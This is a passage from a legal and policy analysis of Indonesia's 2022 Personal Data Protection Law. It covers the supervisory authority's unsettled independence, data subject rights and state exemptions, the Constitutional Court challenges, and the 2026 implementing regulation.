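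The ministry gave up the role of supervisor, which it had defended since the bill reached parliament, and the DPR gave up its say over who would run the new body. The DPR's own draft had already provided for the body to answer to the President, so the DPR conceded nothing on that point. Several members had assumed this in April 2021, and Taufiq had called it certain.

### What Articles 58 to 61 provide

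Article 58 begins almost exactly as it did in the 2020 bill, by giving the government a role in data protection. The next paragraph assigns this work to an institution instead of the minister named in the bill. The President designates the institution, which answers to the President. A presidential regulation is to set out any further rules about it.

Article 59 gives the institution four tasks:

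- setting policy and strategy on data protection
- supervising how controllers and others apply the law
- enforcing the law through administrative measures
- helping people settle disputes out of court

Article 60 lists fifteen powers. The institution can receive and investigate complaints, summon people and public bodies, call experts and demand documents. It can examine electronic systems and premises and access the data held there. If it finds a violation, it can issue orders and impose administrative sanctions. It can also assess whether transfers of data abroad meet the law's conditions, work with foreign authorities, assist the police in criminal cases and ask the public prosecution service for legal help. Article 61 leaves the procedure for using these powers to a government regulation.

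Most of these powers appeared in both drafts of April 2021, since the ministry and the DPR disagreed far less about what the supervisor should do than about which body it should be. The DPR draft went further and would have let the OPDP inspect offices without notice, issue mediation decisions on compensation claims and report regularly to parliament, but Article 60 contains none of these provisions.

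Parliament agreed on the supervisory authority's powers and let the President decide the rest. This resembles Fakrulloh's suggestion on 6 April 2021 that the Panja agree on tasks and powers first and decide at the end whether the body would be independent. Rizaldi had objected that this would leave everyone confused about whom the other articles referred to.

### Is the authority independent?

The statute requires the institution to exist, so a president cannot lawfully abolish data protection supervision. But the institution's form depends on a presidential regulation, which a president can rewrite without the DPR's consent. If the statute had set out the institution's status, as the DPR's draft did, changing it would have required that consent.

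The provisions on the authority are weakest on appointment and removal. Articles 58 to 61 contain no selection procedure, fixed term or list of grounds for dismissal, and they give parliament no part in appointments. A president could write good rules on these matters into the regulation, but he could also appoint an ally and dismiss anyone who investigated a ministry he wanted to protect. Djafar had warned of presidential allies in 2019.

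These articles also do not protect the institution's funding. The DPR's draft had at least named the state budget as a source, although that would not have stopped a government from cutting the amount.

The law does much better on power over ministries. The institution can use its powers against public bodies as well as companies. It also sits outside the communications ministry, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the 2020 bill. One conflict remains, because the institution's head depends on the President for the job. On 8 April 2021, Taufiq asked members to imagine a violation by the State Secretariat or the President's staff office. He thought a supervisor under a ministry would avoid such a case. The institution might well avoid it too.

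In September 2022 Djafar called the bill "good enough", which seems fair on the agency's powers but rather generous on its independence. The communications minister was more accurate in advising against calling the agency independent. Two months earlier, Meutya had presented the same deal as a meeting point between the two sides, and IndonesiaSatu's report of it described the body as independent. Djafar's concern about implementation proved well founded.

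### Four years without an authority

The DPR's draft would have required the government to set up the OPDP within two years, by October 2024. Without that deadline, the presidential regulation moved slowly. Work on a draft ran from late 2022 to 2024. The ministry for administrative reform then took over as formal sponsor, and the President gave permission to proceed on 4 March 2025. An interministerial committee discussed the text until September 2025, and the law ministry began checking it against other legislation in October. Alexander Sabar, a director-general at the communications ministry, gave this chronology to Commission I in February 2026, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026).

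On 27 April 2026, four citizens asked the Constitutional Court to impose a deadline. They were legal consultant Pardamean Sihombing, advocates Eprina Manurung and Christian Adrianus Sihite, and student Matthew Hutasoit. ELSAM was not a petitioner. The petitioners challenged Articles 58(5) and 61, the two provisions that leave the institution and its procedures to later regulations. The court's decision, *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (Mahkamah Konstitusi, 2026), sets out their case.

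They argued that the law, by setting no deadline for creating a supervisory authority, violated the constitutional principle that Indonesia is a state based on law and the constitutional right to legal certainty. The advocates said they had nowhere to take clients' complaints and struggled to prove violations without an authority's findings. Djafar had made much the same point about evidence in 2021. Sihombing, who had written a master's thesis on consumer data, said he could not turn it into a practical handbook while the institution did not exist.

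The petitioners wanted the court to read into both articles a deadline of two years from the day of its decision. They had some precedent, because in a 2024 case on the civil service the court had ordered the creation of an independent oversight body within two years.

On 17 June 2026 the court declared the petition inadmissible because its requests contradicted each other. In the second request, the petitioners asked the court to declare Articles 58(5) and 61 conditionally unconstitutional, but proposed new wording only for Article 58(5). In the third, they asked for the same declaration on Article 61 again, this time with new wording. At a hearing on 7 May, the judges had told them to put each article under its own number, but they did not do this correctly in the revised petition. The court therefore neither endorsed the delay nor decided whether the constitution requires a deadline.

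On 29 October 2026 the Center for Indonesian Policy Studies, a think tank, urged the government to get an independent authority working, give it clear powers, and include civil society and business in writing the remaining rules. Prayoga (2026), in *CIPS Desak Pemerintah Operasikan Otoritas Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi*, noted that the communications ministry was still supervising data protection under more general rules on electronic systems.

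Six days later, Muchtarul Huda, a director at the ministry, said that the draft presidential regulation was final and had gone to the President, now Prabowo Subianto, through the State Secretariat. The ministry had also prepared a task force to manage the handover and keep dealing with incidents in the meantime. Harian Jogja's report again described the future body as independent. Whether it is independent depends on the regulation's rules on appointment, dismissal and funding, which the ministry's announcement did not cover.

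## Rights and state exemptions in the 2020 bill and the final law

Whatever form the authority takes, it will have to work with the rights and exemptions that parliament approved in 2022. Most were already in the 2020 bill, but the negotiators reworded nearly all of them, and a few of the smaller changes are important.

### From data owner to data subject

The January 2020 text, the DPR's *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi*, defined a data owner as an individual who "has" the personal data attached to them. The final text, which the DPR published under the same title, drops "has" and defines a data subject as the individual to whom the data attach. This fits a human rights approach better, because a right is harder to sign away than property. The change had little practical effect. The old definition already described the owner as a data subject,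 and the law still prohibits the unlawful disclosure of data that do not "belong" to the person disclosing them.

In the table, a change counts as meeting or going against an ELSAM demand only if ELSAM's papers or statements address that point. ELSAM wanted strong rights in general, but its views on most of the individual changes cannot be traced.

| Subject | 2020 bill | Final law | ELSAM's demand |
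|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the person | Data owner | Data subject | No traceable position |
| Information on who wants the data and why | Right to ask for it | Right to receive it | No traceable position |
| Correction | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | No traceable position |
| Access | Right to see the data | Right to see the data and get a copy, normally free | No traceable position |
| Erasure | Right without conditions | Right subject to other legislation | No traceable position |
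| Withdrawal of consent | Person gives reasons and evidence | No such requirement | No traceable position |
| Automated decisions | Right to object to those based on profiling | Right to object to any with legal or significant effects | No traceable position |
| Processing under a pseudonym | Right to choose it | Dropped | No traceable position |
| Restriction of processing | Within 48 hours | Within 72 hours | No traceable position |
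| Portability | Right to move data to another controller | Same right, details left to regulation | No traceable position |
| Compensation | Right to sue; also an administrative sanction | Right to sue, details left to regulation | Partly meets |
| Children's data | On the protected list | Also requires parental consent | Partly meets |
| Sexual life or orientation, political views | On the protected list | Removed from the list | No traceable position |
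| State exemptions | Must implement a statute | Same condition, wider scope in places | Goes against |
| Criminal penalties | Individuals and corporations only | Individuals and corporations only | Goes against |

The right to a copy is probably the most useful gain, since people often need one to prove what a controller held. The longer deadlines favour controllers, but 72 hours is still much shorter than the month the GDPR usually allows. The new condition on erasure changed less than it seems, because the 2020 bill had already made the controller's duty to delete subject to other legislation. The final law kept the rights to restriction and portability, although ATSI had asked parliament to delete them.

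Under the 2020 bill, the minister could have imposed compensation as an administrative sanction. The final law omits it from the list of sanctions, so victims lost that route to compensation. Article 12 leaves the details of violations and the compensation procedure to a government regulation, as ATSI had proposed in July 2020. However, the authority may publish the results of its supervision, which could give victims some of the evidence that Djafar wanted them to have. No article requires the authority to give its findings to a court.

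The wording on compensation matches ATSI's request more closely than any of the rights provisions match a request from ELSAM. This does not prove that ATSI caused the change, because officials left many other difficult details to later regulations and may have reached the same solution on their own.

It is also unclear where the law's rule on children's data came from. Article 25, which was not in the 2020 bill, requires special treatment of children's data and the consent of a parent or guardian. Djafar had asked for special rules on children in October 2021, but the bill and the final law are more than two years apart, and comparing them cannot show whether the Panja agreed on Article 25 before or after he spoke. The rule may also have come from the GDPR, which has one on parental consent. Article 25 only partly meets Djafar's demand because it sets no age limit and does not mention the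 child's own rights.

### Sexual life and political views

Both texts divide personal data into general and "specific" data. The explanatory notes to the law describe specific data as data whose processing can do people greater harm, including discrimination. The 2020 list covered:

- health, biometric and genetic data
- sexual life or orientation
- political views
- criminal records
- children's data
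- personal financial data
- other data that legislation adds

The final law removed sexual life or orientation and political views from the 2020 bill's list of specific personal data. It kept the other categories, including financial data, which industry representatives had wanted removed. Both versions treated religion as general data, whereas the GDPR gives special protection to religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

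The ordinary rights and duties still apply to these data after the removal, but some extra precautions no longer do. A controller that processes specific data must first assess the risks, and one whose core business involves large amounts of it must appoint a data protection officer. A dating app or a political consultancy may still have to do both for other reasons, such as systematic monitoring, but the sensitivity of the data no longer triggers either duty.

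A petitioner in the Constitutional Court later argued that the removal could lead to discrimination against gender minorities and to political misuse of data before the 2024 elections. Neither the bill nor the law gives a reason for the removal. Lawmakers' discomfort with the subject might explain the deletion of sexual orientation but probably not the other deletion, and comparing the two texts does not show who asked for either.

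### What the exemptions switch off

Article 15 sets aside five rights where processing serves one of these purposes:

- national defence and security
- law enforcement
- the public interest in running the state
- supervision of financial services, monetary policy, payment systems and financial stability
- statistics and scientific research

In these cases, people cannot demand erasure, withdraw their consent, object to an automated decision, restrict processing or move their data elsewhere. The article does not limit the rights to information, correction, access or compensation.

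This is less generous than it looks, because Article 50 releases controllers from many of the corresponding duties for all of these purposes except statistics and research. They need not correct data, give access, keep data confidential, delete data on request or tell people that their data have leaked. For example, the tax office may have no duty to show taxpayers their files, even though they have a right to see them.

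Controllers must still have a legal basis, secure the data, record how they process it and report leaks to the authority. They must also inform the public if a leak disrupts public services or seriously affects the public interest. A ministry therefore could not lawfully keep a very large leak secret, though it might avoid telling each victim what had leaked.

The negotiators widened the exemptions in two places. The 2020 bill exempted research only if it used aggregate data that could not identify anyone and was connected with running the state. The law drops both limits. The 2020 bill also had its own list of exceptions to confidentiality, for areas such as tax, social security and law enforcement. The law replaces that list with the broad state purposes, including defence and security. They narrowed the exemption for financial supervision, which now applies only to supervision carried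 out in running the state.

The exemption for running the state is the broadest. The explanatory notes to both versions give population administration, social security, taxation, customs and electronic business licensing as examples, and the words "among others" leave the list open. Data from the national health insurance system, which reportedly leaked in 2021, would plausibly fall under social security, even though the people in those records would need notice of a leak.

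Like the 2020 bill, Articles 15 and 50 allow exemptions only to implement a statute. This safeguard partly provides the legality that ELSAM wanted, because a minister cannot create an exemption by decree. But the statute need not mention personal data or specify which rights it limits, and neither article requires an agency to show that setting a right aside is necessary or proportionate. The GDPR allows similar restrictions for similar purposes, but requires them to be necessary and proportionate.

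A tax office has a good reason to refuse when someone under audit asks it to delete their file. It would rarely have a good reason to hide a data leak from that person, since secrecy would not help it collect tax. ELSAM's test would let the office refuse the deletion but would normally require it to disclose the leak, while Article 50 lets it refuse the deletion and hide the leak without explaining why.

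Djafar's "good enough" verdict of September 2022 was about the bill as a whole and does not show that ELSAM accepted this wording.

### The government's reasons and the Constitutional Court

The explanatory notes to the government's 2020 draft justify limits on individuals' rights over their data by the need to balance them against the legitimate rights of the state, which represents the interests of society. This is a reason to have exemptions, but it does not explain why they need to be so broad.

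Dian Leonaro Benny, a private-sector employee from Bekasi, challenged the defence and security exemption on 7 November 2022, three weeks after the law took effect. Benny objected that the law does not define "defence and national security", although the explanatory notes define several of the other exempt purposes. Benny feared that controllers could use the phrase as a pretext for processing people's data without their knowledge.

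The Constitutional Court's ruling on the case, *Putusan Nomor 110/PUU-XX/2022*, records the defence of the clause by parliament (the DPR). The DPR relied on Article 28J(2) of the constitution, which lets statutes limit rights for reasons such as security and public order. It said that the laws on state defence and the police already set the boundaries of the exemption, that the general principles of data processing still applied, and that people kept the right to sue for compensation.

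The point about general principles is somewhat persuasive, because even a security agency must collect data for a specific purpose and limit what it collects to that purpose. The point about compensation is weaker, because an agency that does not have to disclose a leak or give access to a file can leave victims without the information they need to sue.

The Court rejected Benny's argument. It reasoned that the five exemptions belonged together and that the public interest in running the state was a "big house" sheltering the others. It said this interest had no visible limit as long as the state was protecting all its citizens. Defence and security served the same purpose, so the Court did not think the missing definition made the clause unconstitutional.

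This reasoning conflicted with ELSAM's position even more clearly than the clause itself did. Benny had asked the Court to define one exemption, and the Court read it together with the broadest one. But Benny's proposed definition might not have helped much, since it included protecting the nation from "all forms of threat". The petition also did not challenge Article 50, so the Court did not rule on whether an agency may hide a leak from the people affected.

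The DPR answered a parallel petition, case 108/PUU-XX/2022, in the same statement. That case concerned who counts as a controller and the law's exception for personal and household activities, not the state exemptions. The household exception is still in force.

### The same leak at a company and at a ministry

Suppose a company with annual revenue of Rp 1 trillion fails to secure its servers and leaks its customers' records. The authority could warn or fine the company, suspend its data processing, or order it to delete data. Article 57 caps the fine at 2% of annual revenue or receipts, so the company would pay at most Rp 20 billion. Revenue here means gross income from normal activities, so a company that made a loss could still owe a fine.

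The actual fine could be much lower. *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* (Untari, 2026) lists the factors the authority must weigh under Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026, which implements the law. They include the harm done, the length of the violation, the type of data, the number of people affected, and the company's cooperation and ability to pay. The authority may set the fine at zero.

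The administrative sanctions also apply to a ministry that leaks the same records for the same reason, but suspending the population register or the tax system would probably hurt the public more than the ministry.

A fine on a ministry is difficult to calculate. The explanatory notes define revenue in terms of equity and investors, which a ministry does not have. The phrase "annual receipts" might cover a ministry, but the law does not define it. If the ministry collected Rp 1 trillion a year in fees and the authority counted them as receipts, the maximum fine would again be Rp 20 billion. If the ministry were funded entirely by its budget allocation, it is unclear what the 2% would apply to. The regulation sends fines to the state treasury, so any payment would only move money from one part of the state to another.

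The criminal provisions require intent, so they would not apply to either leak if it was an accident. If the company deliberately and unlawfully disclosed the records, it could face a criminal fine of up to Rp 40 billion, ten times the maximum for an individual. A court could also freeze its business or dissolve the company.

The ministry would almost certainly escape prosecution as an institution. The offences apply to "every person", which Article 1 defines as an individual or a corporation. The law defines public bodies separately, and its articles on scope and on controllers list them apart from "every person", although the definition of a corporation, an organised group of people or assets, might seem broad enough on its own to include a ministry. An official who deliberately and unlawfully disclosed the data could still go to prison for up to four years. Djafar's 2020 complaint that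 the bill treated government, companies and individuals unequally therefore still holds.

The final law was more favourable to companies than the 2020 bill. The maximum corporate fine for unlawful use of data fell from Rp 210 billion to Rp 50 billion. Parliament also dropped the specific offence of buying or selling personal data, along with two offences concerning surveillance cameras. Article 17 still prohibits using cameras in public places to identify people, except to prevent crime or enforce the law, but violating it no longer carries a specific penalty. The authority would have to punish a violation as a breach of a more general duty, such as the duty to process data lawfully.

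The offence of disclosure can also affect people whose work involves publishing information about others. Article 65 contains no exception for journalism, academic work or art, and a later Constitutional Court case concerned this omission. The first two petitioners in the decision, *Putusan Nomor 135/PUU-XXIII/2025*, are Masduki, a university lecturer, and Amry Al Mursalaat, an illustrator and caricaturist. Their listed occupations do not connect the case to ELSAM, and whether ELSAM staff were among the counsel is unconfirmed.

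### What the 2026 regulation changed

President Prabowo signed Government Regulation No. 33 on 16 July 2026, but the public did not see it until late August, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). The regulation has 225 articles and takes effect in mid-January 2027.

Much of the new detail helps individuals. PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules*, an article for the marketing trade, gives several examples:

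- Consent is ambiguous, and so invalid, if a company bundles it with its terms and conditions.
- A company may not offer worse service to someone who refuses consent, unless the service really needs the data.
- A child is anyone under 18, and controllers must verify parental consent as far as available technology allows.
- If a controller accepts an objection to an automated decision, it must offer human involvement or another route that does not rely on automation.

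The regulation's official explanation also clarifies which automated decisions affect people significantly, including refusals of credit or employment, different prices based on personal data, and advertising that strongly affects vulnerable groups. The age limit fills the gap in Article 25 of the law and brings the rules on children closer to what ELSAM had requested. The regulation made fewer changes to the rules on specially protected data. Ministries and agencies may add categories in coordination with the authority, but the list still omits sexual life and political views.

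The rules on complaints come closest to meeting Djafar's demand for accountable investigations. The authority has three days to examine a complaint and 14 days for the main investigation, which it may extend by up to 60 days. It must then decide on sanctions within 30 days and publish the decision. A victim could use a published decision in court, although the decision might not establish whose data had leaked or whether the leak caused a particular loss.

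PPC Land reports that if a company objects to a sanction and the authority does not respond within 14 days, the objection succeeds automatically. A new and understaffed authority could lose cases by missing this deadline, and large companies would be best placed to file objections.

None of these changes narrows the state exemptions. A government regulation could define "the public interest in running the state" more narrowly, but it could not repeal Article 15 or Article 50 because it ranks below a statute. Removing either article would require an amendment by the DPR and the President or a new ruling from the Constitutional Court.
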